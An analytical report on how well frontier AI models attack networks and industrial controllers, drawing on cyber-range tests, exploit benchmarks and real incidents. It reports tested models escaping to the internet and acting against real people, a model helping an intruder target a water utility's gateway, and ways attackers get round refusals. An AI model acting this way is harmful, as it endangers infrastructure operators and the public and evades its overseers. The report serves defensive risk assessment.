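AI testers first used capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a model must break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could solve AISI's expert-level puzzles before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time. But each puzzle tests only one skill. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, adds that such puzzles are unrealistic and too simple, and that they poorly represent the monitoring a real attacker would face. AISI therefore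 built its own cyber ranges to test multi-step intrusion.

Tests of exploit development give a model the description of a known flaw and measure how far it gets towards exploiting it. ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in the software that runs scripts in Google's Chrome browser. ExploitGym uses 898 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, the same Chrome software and other programs. OpenAI reports that its model GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored only 39.0% on a version rebuilt from flaws of the previous three months, so the 100% overstates its ability. Older flaws may be easier because the training data include discussions of them.

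The same model scored 42.4% on ExploitGym. The benchmark's designers told Epoch AI that only about 60–70% of the flaws in it allow an attacker's code to run. If so, the model exploited roughly two thirds of the flaws that can be exploited.

Epoch AI points out that no benchmark for finding vulnerabilities is still hard enough to separate the best models. The evidence of how well AI finds them comes from counting the flaws that people find in real software with its help.

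### Time horizons

A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an AI model completes alone at a stated success rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes at 80%, meaning it would complete four in five tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains how the institute arrives at such figures. The institute timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and asked experts to estimate how long the rest would take. It then gave each model up to 2.5 million tokens to attempt each task. (A token is a fragment of text, often a short word.) All the tasks involve finding and using weaknesses in small, self-contained systems.

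In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. The growth follows a simple formula:

horizon after t months = starting horizon × 2^(t ÷ doubling time)

The revision makes a large difference within a few years:

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Time to go from 16 minutes to 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
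| 8 months | 2.8 times | 39 months |
| 4.7 months | 5.9 times | 23 months |

New models soon exceeded both estimates. Less than a year after Sonnet 4.5 came out, Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six tasks that take experts eight hours or more. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time, and solved the sixth after AISI removed the token limit. AISI does not know whether these two models are exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

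AISI can no longer answer that question with this suite, because the longest task takes an expert 12 hours. A model that solves every task might have a horizon of 15 hours or 150. AISI also has few human timings for the long tasks, so one unusually fast or slow expert would shift the result. The trend before Mythos Preview is better supported. The doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out, and data on ordinary software tasks from METR, a research non-profit, imply 4.2 months.

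The token limit makes all the models look weaker than they are. For *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and the security testing company Irregular gave models much larger token budgets. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of between five and six points per doubling.

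A run with 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, and every run cost less than $60. An attacker can therefore afford to spend more for a better chance of success. Each improvement costs much more than the last, but the first few are still cheap.

### The Last Ones

AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a small company's network. A complete attack has 32 steps, from looking around to taking over the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, and the builders left a route for it to find. With up to 100 million tokens per attempt, the models did as follows:

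| Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, as first tested in April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |

On average, Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps and the first version of Mythos Preview completed 22. The later version also completed Cooling Tower, a range that includes industrial equipment.

Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. With three successes in ten, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is 7% to 65%, and with six it is 26% to 88%. The later version of Mythos Preview is probably better than the first, but these results alone do not prove it.

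A 30% success rate may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. If the attempts are independent, five of them give an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) that at least one works. But in a real company, the first failed attempt might set off an alarm that leads defenders to block the other four. The Last Ones had no defenders and few defensive tools, and a model faced no penalty for actions that would trigger alerts. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access.

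### Zero Energy

The institute's next ranges were harder. Zero Energy, the hardest so far, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI took five months to design, build and secure it, with help from the American security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the design. The designers did not deliberately include an attack path. The company's office, management and research divisions each had a separate system of accounts and permissions, administrators worked from a dedicated computer, and automatic protection software ran on the machines.

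*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a task in which the model started with a network connection but no login to the company's systems, and had to gain administrative control over the research division. It received no guidance beyond this goal.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | none | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
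| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A technical fault unrelated to the model cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens in its median run, and its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. It took a little over a third as long as its predecessor and cost about two fifths as much.

These results are statistically much firmer than those from The Last Ones. Twelve successes in twelve runs point to a true success rate above roughly 74% on this network. Because every run attacked the same network, the results give little evidence of how often the model would succeed on others.

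How the models worked may matter more than their score. They formed and tested ideas about how the company's systems behaved, combined what they had learned from different machines, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this on its earlier ranges. A defender who had closed every known route into the company would still have been relying on attackers not to do original research, which used to be a reasonable assumption about most criminals.

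Some news reports compared the five hours of the fastest run with the five months AISI had spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly objects that this compares passing the test with building it. The five months don't show how long a human team would have needed to break in, which might have been days or months.

### How the range differed from a real company

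AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before its release, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The conditions differed from those of a real attack in several ways, most of which helped the model:

| Condition in the test | Compared with a real attack |
|---|---|
| AISI switched off the model's cyber safeguards | easier than for an ordinary user |
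| Nobody, human or AI, responded to alerts | easier |
| A router misconfiguration let the model reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer machines | easier |
| A group of Windows protections, including one for stored logins, was off because it worked badly in the simulation | easier |
| The systems had no software patches from September 2026 or later | slightly easier |
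| The goal was narrow, with no need to stay hidden, keep access or cause damage | easier |
| The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or old equipment | fewer ways in, but less to search |
| The model had no internet access | harder |
| The model had no human help and fairly simple supporting software | harder |

The missing patches matter least to operators of operational technology (OT), since many plants are further behind on patching. The router error is more serious. AISI treats the models as starting from an assumed compromise, as if an attacker already had a foothold, so the result is good evidence about spreading through a network and weaker evidence about getting into one from outside. The next version of the range will test the two starting points separately.

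Safeguards mainly hinder attackers who rely on a public model. OpenAI reports that in its own tests of attempts to trick its models into forbidden cyber assistance, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got through, but an attack needs many answers in a row, and OpenAI also monitors accounts it considers risky. The company gives approved security specialists a more permissive version of GPT-6.2 Astra. To get around these refusals, an attacker would have to pass that vetting, steal an approved account or use an open-weight model.

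The largest gap in the evidence is the absence of defenders. Evading detection is a separate skill from breaking in, and it seems to be improving more slowly. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85%. It scored 52% on evading detection, compared with 51% for the older model.

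Academic tests from the summer of 2026 found similar weaknesses. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) reports that models often left warning signals, walked into honeypots (decoy systems that exist to expose intruders) and behaved differently from one run to the next. *RangeFactory* (2026), which automatically generated 1,148 practice networks, found that models broke into the first machine far more often than they got through a whole chain of them. Both papers predate the Astra models, whose results on Zero Energy suggest that this gap has narrowed considerably. Those results don't show whether the Astra models are harder to detect, because nobody was monitoring Zero Energy for intruders.

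Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not break into fully hardened targets. This seems to contradict AISI, which says its results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for the two Astra models. One way a model can meet OpenAI's definition of that rating is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal. "Hardened" has no fixed meaning, and the results may differ because Zero Energy lacked some protections and had a router error. Most small utilities and freight companies are presumably less well protected than Zero Energy was, so the disagreement makes little practical difference to them.

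Models have also attacked systems outside simulations. CyberScoop reports that in July 2026, models being tested at AISI, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5, reached the internet and engaged in what AISI called "sustained, potentially harmful activity directed at real people". AISI noticed because unusual data transfers were leaving its systems, and an alert company might catch an intruder the same way.

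### Twice as many recorded flaws

The software industry gives most publicly reported vulnerabilities a number in a catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries for the year by 13 November 2026. There were 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of what the company is seeing to people using AI to search for flaws.

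Some of the growth arises because more organisations are now allowed to issue CVE numbers, so more flaws get one, as Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of vulnerabilities, notes. But that gradual change would not by itself explain a sudden surge. The scoreboard listed only 57,883 entries after eight months of 2026. If its count is comparable with VulnCheck's, about two fifths of the year's flaws appeared in the next ten or eleven weeks.

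VulnCheck finds that attackers still exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the share was 1% in July for flaws discovered with AI. A VulnCheck researcher concluded that AI was so far helping those who look for flaws more than those who exploit them.

If the share of published flaws that are exploited is 1.4% in both years, the number exploited roughly doubles with the total, from about 670 in 2025 to 1,400 in 2026. This is a rough calculation, and Zero Day Clock declines to divide the exploited count by the published count because the rules for issuing numbers affect only the latter. The share may also be too low for recent months, because attacks come to light some time after the flaws do.

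One case from November shows how quick and selective attackers are. More than 100 entries appeared that month for flaws in OpenEMR, a free medical records program. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes attacks on decoy copies that VulnCheck set up in seven countries. Attackers began using five of the flaws within 24 hours of CVE numbers being assigned. Over 23 days they made more than 1,000 attacks, but used only six of the new flaws and two older ones. An owner who repaired those eight in time would have been safe from these attackers, but it is hard to know on the first day which flaws attackers will use.

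Public exploit code has grown more slowly than the number of flaws. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had reviewed over 17,800 published exploits and analyses by mid-August, 87% of its total for 2025. At that pace, the 2026 total would be about 40% higher than the 2025 total. Much of the new material is useless. AI-written fakes are common for well-known flaws, and reviewers most often reject submissions because they contain no exploit code. These files are no help to an amateur, who could instead ask a good model for a working exploit.

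### Glasswing and the repair queue

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it also launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to the model and up to $100 million in computing credits so that they can find flaws in their own software before attackers do. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws published by 21 notable organisations and found that the total was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. Palo Alto Networks, one of the participants, said that AI models had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks. The company sells security products, so it has some interest in reporting a striking figure.

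Maintainers are fixing software flaws more slowly than AI finds them. Anthropic publishes a ledger of the flaws its models have found. Infosecurity Magazine reported in November 2026 that VulnCheck had reviewed the ledger and counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, which means about 4% were marked as fixed. Some of the remaining 96% may have been fixed without the ledger showing it, and some may be trivial. The rest are weaknesses that another AI model could also find.

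Glasswing accounts for little of the surge in the catalogue. VulnCheck credited Anthropic with 442 CVE entries by 9 November, around 0.5% of the year's total. The rest came from many researchers and companies with their own AI tools. A slowdown at one laboratory would therefore barely change the number of new flaws an owner has to deal with.

Attackers also use AI to make exploits. In May 2026 Google reported a zero-day exploit that an attacker had made with AI and used in a real attack. A single case is poor evidence of how often this happens, and investigators can seldom tell from an exploit how it was written.

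### Whether the results are exaggerated

Sceptics have accused Anthropic of exaggerating since it announced Mythos Preview. They pointed out that GPT-5.5 did about as well on many tests, and that its release had not led to a catastrophe. In its review, Epoch AI largely agrees with Anthropic about exploit development but is much less sure about finding flaws.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview around 7 months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was 2 to 3 months ahead of the trend. People disagreed about how the two models compare partly because they confused two versions of Mythos Preview. Anthropic had given some testers an early version that was no better than GPT-5.5. Several of the tests were also too easy to show a difference between the two models.

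The rise in flaws found could be due to more spending rather than a better model. If companies spend tens of millions of dollars on searching, they will find more flaws with any decent tool. The case of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, supports this explanation. Its maintainers had already searched the code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. Epoch AI suspects that Mythos Preview's real advantage is that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious. That saves human experts time, and it would save attackers time too.

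The sceptics may well be right that Mythos Preview was a smaller step in discovery than its announcement suggested. That offers little comfort to the owner of a port or a substation, because if older and cheaper models were already good at finding flaws, the ability has been around for longer and more people have it. The dispute is about which model deserves the credit, but the people who decide which attacker a standard should assume need to know what an attacker can do and at what price. On that point, the GPT-6 Astra results have made most of the argument out of date.

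The lack of a catastrophe is a better objection, since a capability that nobody uses does no harm. It could mean that real networks are much harder to break into than test ranges, but it could equally mean that safeguards and vetting work, or that criminals are slow to change methods that still earn them money. The evidence is not enough to tell these explanations apart, and only the first would justify keeping the old assumptions.

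### Skill, time and money

Of the seven attacker inputs, these tests measure skill, time and money fairly well. Zero Energy shows that a person who can state a goal in a sentence and has a model without safeguards could get work that used to require a team of specialists. The expert attacker with few resources, whom the IEC 62443 levels leave out, is now plausible in office networks.

The tests measure how many hours an attack takes, but not how long the intruder can go unnoticed. An attack of 15.4 hours that starts when the office closes at 5 p.m. would end before 8:30 the next morning. GPT-6 Astra's 42.6 hours would fit within a weekend. Either attack could therefore finish before staff who read alerts only on weekday mornings saw them, but the tests don't show how soon a night shift would have noticed.

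Money is the easiest measure to compare. At an assumed $100 an hour, the 20 expert hours for The Last Ones would cost $2,000, while the $168 for a median run on Zero Energy would pay for less than two expert hours. Irregular prefers to measure cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that work. This equals the average cost of a run for a model that succeeds every time, and is more than three times that for a model that succeeds three times in ten. None of these figures includes what an attacker might pay for a stolen login or a way around the safeguards.

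The tests hold access constant because the testers provide it. They measure equipment only when it is software, such as the tools the Astra models built for themselves. Motive is not a factor, because the testers choose the target and nobody risks prosecution.

AI can give an attacker some of the necessary knowledge of a target, but not always all of it. The models explored an unfamiliar company's network and learned which computers trust which, so obscurity protects an ordinary office network less than it used to. An intruder at a waterworks would also have to learn which valve feeds the hospital, and the office network may or may not contain a document with that information.

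## How well AI attacks industrial controllers

An intruder who has taken over a waterworks' office computers still has to make a pump or valve do something harmful. AI models have less knowledge of industrial equipment than of office software. Alias Robotics, a security company that entered an AI system in a 2025 hacking contest on operational technology (OT), said AI had historically performed poorly in OT. One reason it gave was that many industrial devices use their own protocols, the rules by which machines exchange messages. Much of the equipment is also old and has to react within strict time limits.

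The software inside a programmable logic controller (PLC) is also hard to study. Manufacturers usually keep the code secret, and the device offers no easy way to look inside while it runs. By contrast, many office and web programs have public source code, and a researcher can pause them to see what went wrong. Forescout, a company that sells security for connected devices, says attacking a PLC under these conditions is very different from ordinary hacking.

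Control of the PLC is still not enough to cause damage. Closing a valve might burst a pipe, or it might only set off an alarm and send a technician across the river. An attack that does planned damage therefore takes three abilities:

- Recognising an industrial target: noticing that one of several hundred machines on the office network leads to the pumps.
- Taking control of a device: getting the PLC to accept a new value or a new program.
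- Knowing which command does harm: choosing a change that the plant and its safety devices will not simply absorb.

People often have one of these skills without the others. AI models may be just as uneven, so a single score for "attacking OT" can mislead.

### Cooling Tower

In AISI's Cooling Tower range, a model must cross an ordinary IT network before it reaches the industrial controls. In April 2026, the first version of Claude Mythos Preview that AISI tested could not complete the range. It got stuck on the IT sections, and AISI noted that the failure did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial controls.

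In May a newer version of the same model completed Cooling Tower, a simulation of an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI. The Decoder reported that no other model had passed it. Anthropic's update to an existing model made the April result out of date within weeks.

The new score still doesn't reveal how good the model is at the industrial part. A complete attack requires success in both parts:

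chance of a complete attack = chance of getting through the IT part × chance of finishing the OT part

The model's published score of 30% is consistent with different success rates on the OT part, depending on how often the model got through the IT part first. If it always got through, it finished the OT part 30% of the time. If it got through in six attempts out of ten, as often as it completed the office range The Last Ones, it finished the OT part in half of those attempts (0.3 ÷ 0.6). The second figure is only an illustration, because the two ranges differ.

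AISI gave the model initial access to a network that nobody was defending. The result shows that one model could sometimes get from an office foothold to a simulated industrial target without human help. Judging the three abilities separately requires evidence from narrower tests and real attacks.

### Recognising an industrial target

The best evidence that AI can recognise an industrial target comes from a real intrusion. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unidentified attacker broke into nine Mexican government bodies. According to the security company Gambit, the attacker used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for much of the technical work. The OT security company Dragos examined the intrusion at Monterrey's municipal water utility. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* describes both companies' findings.

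The attacker was looking for data to steal, and then learned that the utility's network contained an industrial gateway, which links the office network with the control equipment. Claude identified the gateway as a valuable target. When the attacker told Claude to attack it, Claude tried likely passwords, but none worked because the utility had chosen its passwords reasonably well. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker ever saw anything behind the gateway.

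An ordinary precaution, which many of the Polish wind farms had neglected, stopped the attack before it achieved anything at the waterworks itself. But Claude had explained the gateway's importance to someone who apparently knew little about industrial equipment. Many criminals break into office networks every year to steal data or demand a ransom, and some of them must pass such gateways without noticing. If a model points one out, a thief who has already broken in may acquire a motive to attack a waterworks. That would undermine an owner's assumption that only specialists take an interest in pumps.

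In October 2026, Booz Allen, an American consulting firm, tested AI agents on unfamiliar operational technology (OT) systems in an isolated laboratory. The agents met every objective in eight scenarios. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that in one scenario they went from a compromised machine at the edge of the network to the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. They also moved a robot arm within minutes, according to *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Pogorelec, 2026).

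The score of eight out of eight depends on how hard Booz Allen made the scenarios. Moving a robot arm demonstrates control but not damage, since the arm is designed to move. Booz Allen also has a commercial interest in the result because, according to ExecutiveBiz, alongside its report it introduced a product that lures attackers' AI towards decoys. The test is reasonable evidence that models can find their way around an unfamiliar OT network, but weaker evidence of how they would do at a particular plant.

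Recognition also involves seeing how one machine leads to another. Frenos, another security company, gave ten AI models information about potential industrial targets and asked them to put together the steps of an attack with a specific objective. The researchers ran nearly 17,000 tests, of which 2,520 were attempts at a complete attack plan. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*, gives these success rates:

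| Models | Successful attack plans |
|---|---|
| The three best | about 90% |
| Strongest foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Three models that Frenos considered to be at the frontier | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| Strongest American open-weight model | 5.2% |

Oddly, a model that anyone can download did better than three that Frenos placed at the frontier. Those three may have often refused to help, or they may have been worse at planning. Frenos did not name the models, so nobody outside the company can compare the scores with other tests. It also sells a platform for simulated attacks on OT, according to CIO Influence's *Frenos Launches Industry’s First IT/OT Cybersecurity Intelligence Catalog*, and customers have more reason to buy it if AI looks dangerous.

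The scores may overstate AI's ability, because a plan that looks complete on paper can fail on a device that behaves differently from its manual. They may also understate it. Harry Thomas, a co-founder of Frenos, said that the researchers used a fairly simple setup and that better supporting software could have improved the scores.

Together, the Monterrey case and the two company tests are good evidence that AI can recognise an industrial target. A gateway is one of the easier targets to spot, though. None of this evidence shows whether AI can make finer distinctions, such as picking out the one pump among forty whose failure would leave a hospital without water.

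### Control without an exploit

Many attackers take control of a PLC without exploiting a flaw. Manufacturers supply software for configuring their controllers, and a poorly protected controller on the internet may accept a connection from anyone who has a copy. One group that works this way, which US agencies believe has links to Iran, has attacked controllers in government facilities, water systems and the energy sector since at least March 2026. The FBI found that the intruders had copied project files and falsified the data on operators' screens. Help Net Security's account of the campaign describes no use of AI.

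Far more people look at exposed controllers than try to change anything on them. Between September and November 2025, the network security company Cato Networks counted more than 235,000 automated requests to read data from industrial devices, aimed at 14,426 internet addresses in 70 countries. All the attempts to write data came from one machine. Difficulty connecting was probably not what kept the others from trying.

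In August 2026 five US agencies, including the National Security Agency and the FBI, warned of attackers who use AI against a common family of controllers. Their advisory is NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026). It is the most official evidence so far that AI plays a part in attacks on OT, but it supports some conclusions much better than others:

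| Point | What the agencies report |
|---|---|
| Use of AI | attackers use AI-generated scripts, disguised as monitoring tools; the agencies present this as fact |
| Targets | Siemens S7 controllers in the US that are open to the internet or poorly separated from other networks |
| Weaknesses | known flaws, factory passwords and missing passwords |
| Activity | searching for controllers, and reading and writing data in their memory |
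| Purpose | "likely" long-term reconnaissance and preparation for later disruption |
| Attackers | no name and no country |
| Victims | six main sectors, including energy, water and food, but no companies and no count |
| Physical damage | a list of possible effects, but no actual case |
| Contribution of AI | "dramatically" less expertise and time, without figures |

*NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) likewise describes the attackers as unidentified. They could be a state agency using AI to save its programmers time, or amateurs who could not have written the scripts themselves. Knowing which would help an owner choose between SL 2 and SL 3.

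It is also unclear how much the attackers needed AI. Their scripts rely on a free software library that lets programmers read and write data on these controllers. A competent programmer could have learned to use it without AI, probably in days. Someone who can't program no longer needs to, because a model can write the scripts. The advisory therefore shows that attackers use AI this way, but not that AI made the attacks possible.

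Most of the agencies' advice would protect a controller whether or not a model wrote the script. The agencies tell owners to take controllers off the internet, fix known flaws, set passwords and watch for unusual connections.

### Forescout's experiment with two controllers

An attacker may need an exploit if a controller blocks outsiders or the manufacturer's software does not allow enough control. Forescout tested how much AI helps with this harder work, as Jones (2026) reported on 1 September in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*.

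The company already had a working exploit for one PLC and wanted to adapt it to a similar model from the same manufacturer that had the same known flaw. The researchers gave Claude the old exploit, analysis tools, the second controller and a copy of its software. They started with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which found a possible flaw that nobody had asked about. In later sessions the model crashed the controller.

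Using the crash to take over the controller took much longer. The model followed false leads and analysed unrelated code, and several sessions ended without an answer. The researchers switched to Claude Opus 4.6 with a larger working memory, directed it to the faulty part of the software and helped it read the code. Once it identified why its earlier attempts had failed, it got two harmless test programs running on the controller within 12 minutes.

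The final stage cost $535.74 in model fees and took 8 hours and 32 minutes, spread over several days. These figures exclude the earlier stages and the researchers' pay. The fee is about three times the $168 cost of a median GPT-6.2 Astra run on AISI's hardest office range, where the model had no human help. Forescout accepts that the same researcher might have adapted the exploit faster and more cheaply without AI.

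The researchers then asked the model to turn the exploit into a program for controlling the PLC remotely over a longer period. One of its attempts wrote to the wrong part of the controller's memory and destroyed the device. An attacker who wanted to stay hidden inside the waterworks would have lost the controller and probably alerted the staff, but one who only wanted to stop the pump would have succeeded.

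At the same rate, adapting the exploit to ten more controllers would cost about $5,400 in model fees and take 85 hours of sessions with a specialist on hand. An organised group could afford that, but it is beyond most amateurs, mainly because of the specialist. How long it stays beyond them depends on how quickly models come to need less help. Opus 4.6 completed none of its ten attacks on The Last Ones, and several later models have done much better on office networks. Forescout's result is best read as what an older model could do with an expert's help, and the best models of December 2026 would probably need less of it.

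### PLCBench

*PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed test of AI on real controllers. It connected programmable logic controllers (PLCs) from four manufacturers to simulated physical processes, such as filling a tank or heating a liquid. The controllers ran real programs and exchanged real messages, while a computer calculated how the physical process would respond, so an attack could overfill the simulated tank without causing a real spill.

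Each model received the controller's network address, a description of the process, a harmful goal and readings from the process. It had to work out which protocol the controller used and which locations in the controller's memory affected the process. It had up to an hour and 100 actions, and it succeeded if it kept the process in the harmful state for 30 seconds. Five models each tried every combination of controller and process three times, for a total of 240 runs.

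The researchers recorded how far each run got, which makes it possible to separate control of the device from harm:

| Result | GPT-5.5 (48 runs) | Four other models (192 runs) | All (240 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed a value that the process depends on | 40 (83%) | 97 (51%) | 137 (57%) |
| Held the harmful state for 30 seconds | 38 (79%) | 37 (19%) | 75 (31%) |

The models' success depended heavily on the controller. They obtained valid data in 118 of 120 runs on two of the four controllers, but in only 24 of 120 on the other two, and GPT-5.5 accounted for 16 of those 24. After a model had read valid data, it changed something that mattered in 137 of 142 runs.

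An unfamiliar protocol was thus a serious obstacle for most of the models but a much smaller one for the best. Zhou and colleagues think it slows attackers down, but they warn owners not to treat it as a lasting defence. When they replaced the four controllers with a software version that used one common protocol, the models gained control in all 60 runs. This should worry owners of small sites who count on their mix of equipment for protection, although different passwords at each site would still slow an intruder down.

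The controllers in PLCBench accepted changes from anyone who used their protocol correctly, so an attacker didn't need to steal a password or exploit a flaw. In this respect they resemble the exposed controllers in the Siemens advisory more than the device in Forescout's laboratory. AI can often take control of a reachable, open controller cheaply and without a specialist, but in the public evidence, attacks on properly protected controllers still involve an expert.

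One difference between SL 2 and SL 3 in IEC 62443 is that the SL 3 attacker has skills specific to control systems. GPT-5.5 showed some of those skills in four out of five runs, using free software and no human guidance. An attacker with generic skills and such a model may therefore already be closer to SL 3 than to SL 2, at least against an open controller.

### Knowing which command does harm

People have long argued, and many still do, that none of this matters much without knowledge of the physical process. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, counted roughly forty attacks on industrial organisations in its report on the second quarter of 2026, and only a handful reached machinery. Its researchers described many modern attempts on industrial automation as "timid, lazy, or clumsy". Help Net Security uses the report to argue that process knowledge is the hardest thing for such attackers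 to acquire. It says that sending a command to a controller has been easy for years, but learning which command will wreck a plant takes years of working in an industry.

The main example is an attack on an Israeli food producer. The intruder tampered with the valves of a refrigeration system, flooding the compressors with liquid coolant and destroying them. Engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system because the replacement compressors did not match the old ones. The intruder also locked the operators out by changing the central controller's login details. Profero, the company that handled the response, attributed the attack to an Iranian state-directed group called Cyber Isnaad Front.

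The intruder evidently knew that liquid can damage a compressor, or had help from someone who did. Someone who only wanted to disrupt the company could have switched off the cooling, but the staff would have switched it back on.

The argument also relies on ZionSiphon, a program written to sabotage Israeli water treatment and desalination plants. The security company Darktrace analyzed it and found that its code for spreading on USB sticks works, but the program never reaches the harmful stage. An error in its target check makes it delete itself. The function that should raise the chlorine level only adds text to a file, and the support for industrial protocols is incomplete.

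ZionSiphon is weaker support for the argument than the food plant. It deleted itself because of a programming mistake, which a refrigeration engineer or a water chemist could not have prevented. Its unfinished functions may mean that the developer did not know how a water plant works, but the developer may equally have given up or run out of time. AI models are good at finding mistakes in short programs. If careless programming was the main reason ZionSiphon failed, even a model with no expertise in water treatment would help its developer a great deal.

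In the Monterrey case, Claude recognised a gateway that led to the pumps and so showed the attacker where to go. Destroying a pump takes quite different knowledge, and Claude never got far enough to show whether it could supply that. Help Net Security's reading of the case has a similar flaw, because it treats recognising the gateway as supplying exactly the knowledge whose scarcity had kept such attacks rare.

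Kaspersky also expects attackers to eventually gain knowledge they lack from the technical problems that industrial companies describe to public AI models. That would require developers to train models on those conversations, and the models to then reproduce the details for other users. This is possible, but there is no known case of it.

### Two kinds of process knowledge

"Process knowledge" can mean general engineering knowledge, such as the fact that liquid coolant ruins a compressor, which refrigeration technicians learn early in their training. It can also mean local knowledge, such as which output of which controller opens a particular valve.

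A model trained on textbooks and manuals probably already has much of the general knowledge. Textbooks don't cover the details of a particular site, but a model can read thousands of engineering documents from the office network in an evening. It can also experiment on the controller and observe the results.

PLCBench tested how well such experiments work. The researchers hid the link between the controller's memory and the process, and the models had to find it by trial and error. Their success after gaining control depended on how complicated the process was:

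| Simulated process | Runs that gained control | Runs that then held the harmful state |
|---|---|---|
| One tank | 34 | 25 (74%) |
| Heating | 36 | 20 (56%) |
| Mixing and evaporation | 34 | 19 (56%) |
| Four connected tanks | 33 | 11 (33%) |

The four connected tanks were the hardest to attack because the goal was to overfill one while keeping another within a narrow range, and each change affected several tanks. In the heating process, a safety function forced cooling if the liquid became too hot, so a crude attack triggered the cooling and failed.

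GPT-5.5 did far better than the other models. It held the harmful state in 38 of the 40 runs in which it gained control, while the others held it in 37 of 97. It succeeded at least once with each of the sixteen combinations of controller and process, and all three times with nine of them.

Extra information about the process also helped the models, though by much less than the gap between GPT-5.5 and the rest. In a further 90 runs on three of the processes, the researchers showed the models additional readings from inside the plant, and success after gaining control rose from 44% to 64%. The screens that operators use to understand a real waterworks would help an intruder's model in the same way. Zhou and colleagues recommend giving people detailed readings without automatically giving them permission to change anything.

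The safety functions in the test had gaps that an accident would seldom expose. In the single tank, emergency draining began when the tank was 90% full, but the harmful state began at 85%. If a valve stuck, the level would normally rise straight through that range and trigger the draining. An attacker can hold the level just below 90%, and 25 runs kept the tank in the harmful range. The control programs were the researchers' own, so the result does not show that the manufacturers' products have the same gap. But engineers who design protection against equipment failures may well leave similar gaps in real plants.

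PLCBench shows that a good model can acquire some local process knowledge by experimenting. Its serious limit is that it does not test whether a model can choose a damaging goal. The researchers told each model what harm to aim for, such as a temperature above 130°C, and the model had to find out how to produce it. The intruder at the Israeli food plant had to know both what would be harmful and how to make it happen.

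In a real plant, trial and error can also expose the attacker. The PLCBench models tried one change after another on a simulated process with no operators watching. When GPT-5.5 succeeded, it typically took 38 actions. At a staffed waterworks, some of those actions would probably move a pressure reading or set off an alarm, and the operator could switch the pump to manual control. At an unattended pumping station at night, they might go unnoticed until morning.

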